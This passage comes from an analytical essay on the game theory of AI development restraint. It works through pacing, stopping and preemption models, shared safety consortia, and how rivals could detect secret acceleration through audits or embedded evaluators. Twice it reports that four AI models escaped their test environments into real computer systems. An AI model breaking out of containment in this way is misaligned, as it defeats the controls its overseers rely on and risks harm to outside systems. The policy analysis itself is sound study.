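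Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could still use all the existing models, so the delay cost little at first. The cost would come later. If, pessimistically, all future growth depends on the next model and slips by six weeks, then at 45 per cent growth a quarter, revenue would be about 16 per cent lower at any later date than it would have been without the delay. That is about 2.7 billion dollars in a quarter that would have brought in 17 billion. thezvi gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter, or a little under 2 billion dollars, so losing 2.7 billion in revenue would wipe out the profit unless costs fell too. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can improve and sell its existing models in the meantime.

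Anthropic may have lost more through an earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published by thezvi, also reports Amodei's statement that the company has given up revenue at many points for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, and he puts no figure on the money in either statement.

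These costs mostly measure E rather than C, because Anthropic slowed down while others carried on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If every laboratory paused for the same six weeks, none would lose ground to the others. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors. A shared pause could still delay that revenue.

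According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. If stricter safety rules led every developer to turn such customers away, the developers would all lose this income, so it counts in favour of D.

Accidents reduce D. NDTV reports that four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, and that the company then suspended some security tests and paused its riskier training environments. Haste can therefore cause delays. An accident could also provoke a government to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that an official order against one company's models might make OpenAI hesitate to release its own, for fear of losing billions in revenue. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the optimistic view as slow AI is smooth AI and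 smooth AI is fast AI. If Rao is right, companies would earn more by going slowly together, and C would exceed D.

For companies, F very likely exceeds C, because a laboratory with a clear lead can take its rivals' customers. It is unclear whether C exceeds D. D may well be higher on revenue alone, and because there has never been a period of mutual restraint, we can't yet tell whether lower computing costs and fewer accidents would make up the difference.

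### What states earn

A government also counts benefits that never appear in a company's accounts, such as better medicine, scientific discoveries and military strength. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates of AI's value to the world economy as high as 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year. This is far more than the developers earn, but it includes all of AI's value, while the difference between C and D depends only on the part that slower development would postpone.

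Slower development could do little economic harm before AGI. Countries gain by putting AI to use, and if institutions need more than a decade to absorb the systems they already have, as Observer's estimate suggests, countries would still have plenty to gain from those systems while frontier development slowed. Abraham and colleagues note that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models and China on spreading them through its economy. If so, China might lose less from slower development before AGI, and the two countries could have different values of C − D.

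The harm from delay is harder to dismiss in medicine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues for slowing down. Some of these cures might come from systems short of AGI. If so, a government that showed restraint would delay them in every round.

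Military benefits work differently because they depend on a lead. If two rivals both acquire better cyberweapons, both have paid for them and neither has gained an advantage. Mutual restraint saves that money, so C exceeds D. But a state that advances alone gains a great deal, which makes F large too. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei objects to a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a reason to fear being the only one to stop, so it concerns E and the final prize rather than C.

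C is therefore more likely to exceed D for two rival states that care mainly about each other's military power than for two companies in a growing market. A state that cares mainly about medical progress could still prefer the race. A government and its companies may also disagree, since the companies keep the revenue from fast development while the public suffers much of the harm from accidents.

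### Young's model of shared safety work

Developers might raise C by working on safety together. In *Who's Driving?*, Young models developers who choose in each round how much computing power to commit and whether to add what they learn to a common pool of knowledge. A developer's payoff rises with its own capability, the size of the pool and the strength of a joint security system, and falls as its rivals become more capable. Developers that share also receive a bonus proportional to the pool. This bonus grows as more developers share, which Young calls a network effect in safety.

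Suppose each contribution is worth 1 to everyone and the bonus is a tenth of the pool. A laboratory that joins four others gains 1.5, with 1 coming from its own contribution and 0.5 from the bonus. One that joins nine others gains 2, and the increase comes entirely from the larger bonus. But a laboratory that stays out still collects 4 or 9 from the others' contributions, because Young's formula lets outsiders use the pool.

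The consortium that Young proposes would be stricter. Full members would share model weights (the learned settings that make up a model), and a member would lose access within 72 hours of a verified violation. Access would then be part of C but not of D, as restraint requires. But a member could copy the latest weights just before leaving, which would raise F. Young also acknowledges that American and Chinese blocs might form separate consortia, each of which would help its members race against the other bloc.

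Young's main theorem states that full cooperation and sharing can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium if network effects are strong enough, verification is cheap enough and punishment is severe enough. Young's proof sketch relies on Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem for games in which everyone sees what the others do, but in Young's own model an audit catches a cheating developer only 80 per cent of the time. Young also treats the payoffs in the sketch as fixed, although knowledge and capabilities grow from round to round. The payoff for cooperation doesn't depend on how many developers take part, so the central calculation leaves out the network effect that motivates the model.

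There is also a problem with a sign. Take a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, with δ at 0.8. Young's condition on punishment requires a penalty of at least 5/0.8 = 6.25. The text describes the penalty as a loss, but the formula uses it as a payoff, so a developer would get more from being punished than from defecting. If the penalty counts as a loss, cooperation requires a δ of only

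(5 − 3)/(5 + 6.25) ≈ 0.18

With this correction, whether restraint holds depends almost entirely on the size of the penalty. But the sketch doesn't show that the other developers would be willing to impose a severe one.

A second theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of defection. The limit falls as audits become more frequent, penalties harsher and the time between agreed milestones longer. Young gives an intuition for the theorem but doesn't derive it. Doubling every payoff in a game would double the penalty and so lower the limit, but it wouldn't change the players' choices. This suggests that the formula doesn't describe how players would behave.

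AGI never arrives in Young's model, so no developer can win the race and end the game. Even a complete proof would show only that shared work can keep a group together when winning is impossible.

### Raising C or lowering F

In the running example at h = 0.2, restraint is worth 6.6 more than acceleration to a country whose rival uses the grim trigger. Adding 1 to C widens that margin by 4, because the country collects C in four rounds on average. Subtracting 1 from F widens it by only 0.8, because the country accelerates alone for just one round and AGI may arrive during that round. If rivals can't respond to each other, the two changes have the same effect.

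Joint infrastructure, such as a shared computing centre, raises C if developers lose access when the agreement collapses. If it raised C from 3 to 5, the highest h at which restraint holds would rise from 0.37 to 0.47.

A government could also offer procurement contracts worth 2 a round to any developer that shows restraint. This too would raise C to 5 and the limit to 0.47. But the developer would keep its contracts while a rival raced, so E would rise from 0 to 2. As with the customers who pay extra for a careful supplier, the threat to retaliate would then fail when h is below about 0.06. Contracts worth 3 a round could make the threat unnecessary. C would be 6 and F still 5, so restraint would hold for h below 1/12 even if rivals couldn't respond.

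Liability that cost every accelerating developer 2 a round would change incentives as much as contracts worth 2, because either one shifts the difference in payoff between restraint and acceleration by 2. Liability would be cheaper for the government, which has to pay for contracts as long as restraint lasts, whereas developers pay damages only if they accelerate. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors of lawsuits over harm caused by its models, so companies already take some account of liability. But liability lowers F only to the extent that hasty developers pay more than careful ones, and no court could collect damages from a rival state.

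Nolan reports that Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. Such a law would slow all American developers together, so none would lose ground to another. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and according to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of theirs.

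Shared safety research can make restraint harder to sustain, even though its supporters intend the opposite. If the results are public, developers can use them while racing, so they add as much to D and F as to C. If they also make racing safer, K falls and developers have less to fear from an agreement collapsing. In the running example, cutting K from 5 to 2 lowers the highest h at which restraint holds from 0.37 to 0.27. The research could still be worth doing, because each country in a race would then lose 2 instead of 5 when AGI arrived.

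## What if a shared disaster, not a prize, ends the game?

If racing causes a disaster that restraint would prevent, a higher risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. In the RAND model, a higher chance of AGI makes restraint harder to sustain, because AGI arrives whatever the countries do, and one of them wins.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms that sell AI. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Neither can win outright, but if AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good.

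### The pacing model

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. Progress accumulates, unlike in the RAND model. Safety, which represents research on controlling AI and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability exceeds safety. The hazard rate is then λ, which may rise as the gap widens.

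Full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is greater than β, both firms earn more when both advance. They discount future profits at rate r.

For example, let α be 2, β be 1, r be 3 and g be 0.5, all per decade, and let λ be the same at any distance above safety. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β = 1, or roughly 10 per cent a year. If both advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow half as fast.

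If both firms start level with safety and pace forever, each gets a stream of profits that grows at rate 0.5. Discounted at rate 3, that stream is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 decades, or four years, of profit at the current rate. If both race forever, each gets 1/(3 − 1 + λ), or 1/(2 + λ). The hazard λ works like extra discounting because a firm earns nothing after a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on both firms' positions. If the firms are level with each other, they race while they are below safety, where racing carries no risk, and then advance at speed g. If they are slightly above safety, they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader does whatever serves it best, which may be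 to pause at once, race a little further first, or never slow down.

### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh first consider Markov perfect equilibria, which are subgame-perfect equilibria in which firms base their choices only on their current positions. Their Theorem 1 divides the possible hazards into three ranges. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In the example, these are 0.5 and 1, or disaster risks of roughly 5 and 10 per cent a year.

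| Hazard (λ) | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.357 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.286 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing permanent racing with permanent pacing. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, but they face a hazard of λ. If λ is below 0.5, the faster growth outweighs the hazard. A firm can also secure at least the racing payoff on its own by racing, because it gets that much if its rival races too and more if its rival is slower. Below the cutoff, it therefore won't accept pacing forever.

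The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is ahead of its rival and level with safety. If it slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α = 1 in profit growth but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If λ is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival never will, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

Between the cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard that rises with distance from safety and affects the value of racing as much as a constant hazard of 0.9 would. In their example, the leader is level with safety and could pace for two years before its rival caught up. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Pacing is worth 0.340 if the rival will keep racing after it catches up, and by their formula about 0.370 if the rival will then pace too. The leader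 should therefore pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 17 per cent.

Even in this range, pacing may come too late. With a constant hazard of 0.8, firms whose AI is equally advanced and ahead of safety will pause for at most about a year while safety catches up. If the pause would take longer, racing is worth more to them, and they race even under the pacing strategy. An agreement to pace would therefore do little for firms that had already let AI get far ahead of safety.

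Theorem 1 is about these two strategies and doesn't rule out all others. Above the upper cutoff, always racing is not an equilibrium, but firms might still race from some positions in another equilibrium. Below the lower cutoff, the theorem rules out pacing forever from a starting point level with safety, but not slowing down for a while. Fudenberg and Koh say that only pacing survives when risk is high. This is true of the two strategies, but the theorem doesn't prove it for equilibria in general.

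Even in the low-risk case, with a hazard of 0.3, firms that race forever are certain to suffer a disaster eventually, after 33 years on average. They race anyway because they discount later profits and because in the model they consider only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Faster safety and more patient firms

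If the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, Theorem 1 uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the actual hazard starts at zero and reaches 1.6 after five years of racing.

Proposition 1 shows that faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with a constant hazard, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because paced firms now grow almost as fast as racing ones. At a hazard of 0.45, the only equilibrium switches from racing to pacing. When the hazard rises with the distance between AI and safety, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because that distance grows more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that this never outweighs the first effect if each further step AI takes ahead of safety adds no more to the hazard than the one before.

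Patience also favours pacing, but only if the hazard rises during the race. Patient firms give more weight to the later years, when the hazard is highest. In the rising-hazard example, increasing r from 3 to 7 lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.47. This is below the lower cutoff, so the firms would race. With a constant hazard, r has no effect on either cutoff.

### Grim trigger and other equilibria

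Fudenberg and Koh then allow strategies that depend on the whole history of play. Their Proposition 3 shows when the threat of a permanent race (the grim trigger) can sustain pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent pacing can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome exactly when, at every point on the pacing path, each firm values continued pacing at least as much as mutual racing. In the example, this covers hazards between 0.5 and 1.

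The limit on the hazard makes the threat credible. If the hazard is within that limit, racing is always the best reply to a firm that races, and no equilibrium leaves either firm worse off than mutual racing. So no other threat could sustain pacing where the grim trigger fails. The result also holds for profit functions other than the exponential one in the example, as long as a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough and its rival's progress never raises them.

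The condition doesn't include a one-time gain from surprise, because the firms can immediately see and respond to each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing becomes harder to sustain if progress stays hidden for a while.

The pacing strategy can sustain the same outcome with a milder response. If one firm moves slightly ahead, the other catches up, both wait for safety, and then they resume pacing. Unlike under the grim trigger, a small mistake doesn't end cooperation.

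Theorem 2 has two parts about subgame-perfect equilibria in general. The first gives conditions under which firms that start level with safety race forever in every such equilibrium, whatever threats and promises they make. The effective hazard must be below the lower cutoff, and r plus the effective hazard must exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. Since r is 3 there, the theorem doesn't rule out an equilibrium with some restraint. If r were 5, it would rule this out for any constant hazard above zero and below 0.5.

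The second part gives an upper limit on the probability of a disaster by any given date. A firm can always secure the racing payoff by racing, but it may secure more by pausing, because its rival, then alone at the frontier, would lose its own profits in a disaster and so has a reason to be careful. Repeating this argument from earlier and earlier starting points raises the payoff each firm can secure. The more danger the firms accept, the less profit they can expect to share, so an outcome too risky to give both firms what they can secure isn't an equilibrium. The proof requires r > α and g > 1/2, which the example just misses.

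Cooperation between firms can increase risk. Proposition 2 shows that if r + λ is less than α and λ lies between the two cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. They take turns at risky development, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. The condition holds, for example, when r is 1.1 and λ is 0.6. Patience normally supports restraint in repeated games, but here it can also support an agreement to take turns running risks.

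### Why a likelier ending has opposite effects

In both models, the chance that the game ends makes later payoffs count for less. In the RAND model, restraint can't lower this chance, so the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI becomes more likely. In the pacing model, only firms that get ahead of safety face the hazard. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the value of racing from 0.435 to 0.357 and leaves the value of pacing at 0.4.

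The effect reverses if the firms can't prevent the ending. Suppose some other event, such as a war, could end both firms' profits at a rate of 4 per decade whatever they did. This would be the same as adding 4 to r, which is enough to make the firms race instead of pace in the example with the rising hazard.

Greater danger makes restraint easier in both models, whether it comes from a larger catastrophe cost K in the RAND model or a larger λ here. But news that AGI is close may imply both a greater danger and a nearer prize, so it could make developers either more or less willing to hold back.

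### Prizes, safety research and unknown risks

A decisive prize would weaken the case for pacing. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and racing also brings AGI at a rate of 0.2 per decade, while pacing never does. AGI ends the contest, with a large payoff for the winner and a small one for the loser. The firms then prefer to race if the average of those two payoffs is more than 2.5 times what pacing forever would be worth at that point. A fairly remote prize can therefore make racing preferable even if neither firm gets a head start. If a rival needed time to respond, the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's would add to the temptation to race.

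The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed is also questionable, because much safety research takes place inside the racing firms. If firms that paced put the resources they saved into safety and raised g from 0.5 to 0.7, pacing would be worth 0.435 and would beat racing at any constant hazard above 0.3. But safety researchers may also need to study the most advanced models. If safety advances at 0.8 during a race but only at 0.5 under pacing, racing in the rising-hazard example is worth 0.407 instead of 0.345, and the firms would rather race.

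In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) assumes that safety progress depends on funding. An intermediary would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them for each deal and spend the fees on safety research. The fee is meant to cover the harm from the faster AI progress that sharing allows. Kapelko warns that work funded as safety research can also improve capabilities. If enough of it does, each further deal speeds up AI more than safety, so expanding the scheme makes matters worse.

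Firms also don't know the hazard, and this uncertainty favours racing. If both know that it is 0.6, racing is worth 0.385 and they prefer to pace. If they think it equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, the average is still 0.6, but racing is worth (0.5 + 0.3125)/2 = 0.406, so they prefer to race. The possible gain from a harmless race outweighs the possible loss from a dangerous one because, for a firm that discounts heavily, each further increase in the hazard reduces the value of racing by less than the last.

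Disagreement about the hazard can be just as damaging. If one firm believes the hazard of racing is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.8, the first would rather race forever than pace forever, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. The model also assumes that firms agree on the current state of safety and that pacing removes all the risk. If pacing left a hazard of 0.4, the hazard of racing would have to be at least 0.9 before firms preferred to pace, because their choice depends only on the difference between the two hazards.

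### If deployment is final

In the pacing model, a firm can change its speed at any time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, instead studies a choice that a developer can't reverse. The first developer to deploy AGI ends the race. If the AGI is safe, that developer gets most of the value and its rival a small share. If it isn't, both suffer the same ruin.

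Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100, the rival's share is 10 per cent, deployment costs 10, and the AGI has an even chance of being safe. If ruin means a loss of 100 for each developer, the expected loss K is 50. The developer that deploys first expects 45 − 50 − 10 = −15, and its rival expects 5 − 50 = −45. Both expect to lose, but the one that deploys expects to lose less. Doubling K lowers the payoffs to −65 and −95 and leaves the gap between them at 30.

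Tan calls this the suicide region, the range in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With these numbers, it covers any AGI worth between 25 and 133. If K doubles, the upper end rises to 244 and the lower end stays the same. Kapelko derives the exact condition for the region to exist. In this example, K only has to exceed 1.25. Tan gives a different condition, which includes the value of the AGI and doesn't follow from his two thresholds.

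But the calculation compares deploying first with deploying second, and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If both developers waited, each would get 0, which is better than −15, so a developer that expected its rival to wait would wait too. Tan defends the omission by treating the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. This may be realistic, but it rules out restraint from the start, when the question is whether restraint can last. His result therefore doesn't show that a larger disaster could never support an agreement.

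Tan also shows how a larger disaster could make a developer more eager to deploy. If a developer thinks its AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, deploying first prevents an expected loss of 10, and this benefit grows with the size of the disaster. If two developers each believed this, at least one would be wrong, but both would hurry to deploy.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs directly. One is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which in the example would have to be about 45 per cent for developers to wait until deployment benefited the two of them together. Another is to make the first developer post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice one developer's loss from ruin, which Tan accepts nobody could pay if the ruin were global.

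### If stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine the opposite case, in which a firm can stop developing but never resume. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops. The risk comes from developing the technology, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Take α = 2 and β = 1 again, and suppose the hazard starts at 0.5 per decade and doubles about every seven years of development. A firm gains by continuing alone as long as its profit growth, α, exceeds the hazard. So if each firm can see the other stop, both stop when the hazard reaches 2, after about 14 years. They would do better to stop together when it reaches α − β = 1, after about seven years. But if one stopped then, the other would continue alone until year 14, and the first couldn't start again to punish it.

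The threats that folk theorems rely on are missing here, because a firm that has stopped cannot resume and so has nothing left to threaten with. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so could support stopping at the date that is best for both, but it could also sustain races longer than 14 years.

With other profit functions, the firms may stop at different times. Fudenberg and Koh show that the technology always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and never past the point where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop.

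The danger deters the firms because stopping removes it. If the technology they had already built remained dangerous forever, a firm would stop only if its profit growth, α, was no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which further development raises the hazard. A severe but constant hazard would then never stop the race, because the firms would face it whether or not they stopped. In the example with the doubling hazard, that ratio is always below 1 and α is 2, so they would never stop. In the pacing model, existing AI also remains dangerous during a pause, but safety eventually catches up with it.

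Stopping is harder when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 1, a discount rate of 0.1, an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. If these are yearly rates, stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to a firm, and racing forever is worth 1.2 years. Yet racing forever is still an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If firms learn sooner than that, every equilibrium ends the race, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may race past the point where they should stop. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as firms learn faster.

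Doubts about whether a rival will stop are a greater threat to restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh model this uncertainty by supposing that each firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In their example, if news takes two years on average and each firm sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. At 50 per cent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 per cent. These thresholds are low because racing is so much worse than stopping in this example.

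Faster news can also destroy an agreement. Suppose each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, two rational firms can agree to stop at once. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they race forever, because each waits for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon see it and stop too.

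## Can secret acceleration be detected and punished?

Rivals can, within limits, deter secret acceleration even when their evidence is unreliable or late. Unreliable evidence means they sometimes have to punish each other when nobody has cheated, and late evidence may let a cheat gain too much before punishment begins. In the pacing model, where racing risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, the longest delay that restraint can survive depends on how dangerous racing is.

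At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer that every developer pause, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Rivals can enforce an agreement only if they can detect violations and are willing to punish them.

### Punishing on unreliable evidence

In the RAND model, each country sees what the other did after every round. Suppose instead that a round of acceleration comes to light only with probability d, and that restraint never looks like acceleration. Let S be the expected total of a country that accelerates in secret until its rival notices. In the running example with an arrival probability of 0.2, accelerating alone is worth 18.2 in a round, and the race that follows detection is worth 59, so

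S = 18.2 + 0.8(59d + (1 − d)S)

Restraint is worth 72, which is at least S when d is about 0.37 or higher. If the arrival probability is 0.1, a d of 0.14 is enough, but if it is 0.3, d must be at least 0.69. The closer AGI is, the fewer chances a rival has to catch a cheat before the game ends.

False alarms are a different problem. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) studies a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may be due to cheating or weak demand. In the paper's equilibrium, whenever the price falls below a trigger level, the members compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to colluding.

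Suppose the two petrol station owners can no longer see each other's prices. They see only a daily trade report, which contains a warning of price-cutting on 10 per cent of days when both charge the high price and on 60 per cent of days when one undercuts. On average, an owner still earns 3 a day if both prices are high, 5 if she undercuts and 1 if both are low. If each warning starts a price war, undercutting gains her 2 today but raises the chance of a price war by 50 percentage points, so a price war must cost her at least 4 in today's terms to deter her. With δ at 0.9, three days of low prices are slightly too few and four are enough. With four, each owner averages about 2.53 a day. The grim trigger would also deter undercutting, but a false warning would end cooperation permanently after ten days on average, and the owners would average only 2.05.

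Neither owner undercuts in this equilibrium, so both know that every warning is false. They still have to fight the price war after a warning, because if they ignored warnings, either could undercut without being punished.

Greater patience doesn't remove this loss. As long as price wars hurt both owners equally, each owner has a 10 per cent chance every day of losing at least 4, so neither can average more than 2.6. The waste arises because a warning doesn't show who undercut. If it did, the owners could shift profit from the suspect to her rival, for example by letting him undercut her for a while, instead of both losing money.

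*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than the minmax payoff, if the public signals are informative enough. The signals must meet two main conditions. Under individual full rank, each of a player's actions changes the probabilities of the signals in its own way, so she can't disguise one action as another or as a random mix of others. Under pairwise full rank, the signals also distinguish one player's departure from another's. The theorem also needs full dimensionality, so that the players can reward or punish one player without doing the same to the others.

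If two players have two actions each, pairwise full rank requires at least three possible signals. A report that shows only whether someone cheated has two possible signals, so it fails this condition. In the AGI race, a jump in worldwide demand for chips has a similar limitation because it suggests that somebody is accelerating but doesn't show who. Separate audits of each developer could meet the condition.

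### Why more frequent checks may not help

When rivals see each other's moves perfectly, shorter rounds make restraint easier, because a cheater gains less before the others respond. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) show in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that shorter rounds may not help when evidence is poor, because each round then also provides less evidence of cheating.

Suppose a laboratory publishes an average of three safety results a year if it keeps to an agreement, and one if it has moved staff to racing. Its rival could punish it for any period without a result. The rival could instead watch for security incidents, which average one a year if the laboratory keeps to the agreement and three if it races.

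| Evidence that triggers punishment | Chance if honest | Chance if cheating | False alarms relative to deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety result in a year | 5% | 37% | 0.16 |
| No safety result in a week | 94% | 98% | 25 |
| An incident in a week | 1.9% | 5.6% | 0.51 |
| Four or more incidents in a year | 1.9% | 35% | 0.06 |

The last column divides the chance of a false alarm by the extra chance of punishment that cheating creates. Multiplying this ratio by the gain from cheating in one period gives the loss from false alarms in that period. In the petrol example, the ratio was 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the gain was 2, so the loss was 0.4.

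Punishing every year without results would rarely trigger punishment, but punishing every week without them would trigger it almost every week. As the period shrinks, the ratio grows without limit and cooperation becomes impossible. Incidents are better evidence over short periods, because an honest laboratory rarely has one in a given week. However, punishing single incidents never brings the ratio below one half, while an annual review that punishes only four or more incidents lowers it to 0.06.

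Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce find that players can benefit from receiving information in batches. An auditor who reports once a year might support a more productive agreement than one who reports every week, although a cheat would have up to a year before anyone responded.

### How long can racing stay hidden?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study delay without noise. Each firm learns exactly what its rival has built when the rival releases it, after a lag L. Until its release, a new model earns nothing and poses no danger. Both firms start by pacing, and each continues until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, after which it races forever.

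The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, all per decade. Compared with pacing, racing in secret raises the racer's profit growth by (1 − g)α = 1 while its rival is still pacing, and by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 after the rival responds. The racer faces the hazard λ in both periods, so if λ is between 0.5 and 1, it gains from racing until its rival responds and loses afterwards. A longer lag before the response lengthens the profitable period.

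Let B(L) be the value of secret racing, counted from the release of the first secretly developed model. With a constant hazard,

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(1.5+λ)s) ds + e^(0.5L) ∫ from L to ∞ of e^(−(2+λ)s) ds

The 1.5 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the firm's own growth, plus 0.5 for the harm done by a rival advancing at half speed. It becomes 2 when the rival races too. The factor e^(0.5L) reflects the lead that the firm built up in secret and never loses. Working out the integrals gives

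B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − 0.5e^(−(1.5+λ)L)/((1.5 + λ)(2 + λ))

Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no greater than the value of permanent pacing, which is still 0.4. Setting the two equal and solving for the lag gives the maximum,

L* = −ln(0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ))/(1.5 + λ)

| Hazard (λ) | 0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ) | L* in decades | L* in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.832 | 0.088 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.448 | 0.349 | 3.5 |
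| 0.9 | 0.232 | 0.609 | 6.1 |
| 1 or more | 0 or less | no limit | no limit |

For example, at a hazard of 0.8, racing is worth 0.357 if the rival responds at once, 0.373 if it responds after one year and 0.410 if it responds after five years. Racing would be worth only 0.435 even if the rival never found out, so a moderate increase in danger can cancel the advantage of secrecy.

Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 gives the general result. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't be sustained at any lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained at every lag. Between these cutoffs, pacing can be sustained at lags up to L*, provided that the hazard stays below (1 − g)α however far AI gets ahead of safety. If the hazard can rise past that limit, their proof still shows that pacing fails when B(L) exceeds the value of pacing, but it doesn't show that pacing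 can be sustained otherwise. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The assumption that unreleased models are harmless matters because models can do damage before release, as when four of Anthropic's models got out of their test environments. If danger began as soon as a firm built a model, a firm racing in secret would bear the risk before it earned any extra profit, which would make cheating less attractive. But an agreement would then have to limit internal models as well as released ones, and a disaster caused by one firm's secret project could harm firms that had kept to the agreement.

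Greater danger also makes delay more tolerable in the two economists' other model, where stopping is final. With a constant hazard, racing forever remains an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes longer, on average, than (λ − α + β)/(rα) to arrive. In the example with a limit of 15 years, doubling the hazard from 1 to 2 would raise the limit to 35 years.

### What can rivals see in late 2026?

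Released models are easy to observe because anyone can test them. Internal models are harder to observe, and a developer can have one for several months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In the pacing example, a four-month detection lag would raise the lowest hazard at which pacing can survive only from 0.5 to about 0.54. The payoffs in that example are invented, though, and the release date is an unreliable measure of the lag, because a rival may hear of a model before its release and a developer that uses a model only for its own research may never release it.

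Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress. They mention an "embedded evaluator", an outside body that tracks research inside a company, and give METR, which tests AI models, as an example. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Such an evaluator could help sustain pacing only if it saw the most advanced work, reported what mattered to the company's rivals and had their trust. Companies in one country might accept the same evaluator, but it is harder to imagine one that both the American and Chinese governments would admit to their most sensitive projects.

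The tools for a wider agreement are unfinished. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop them.
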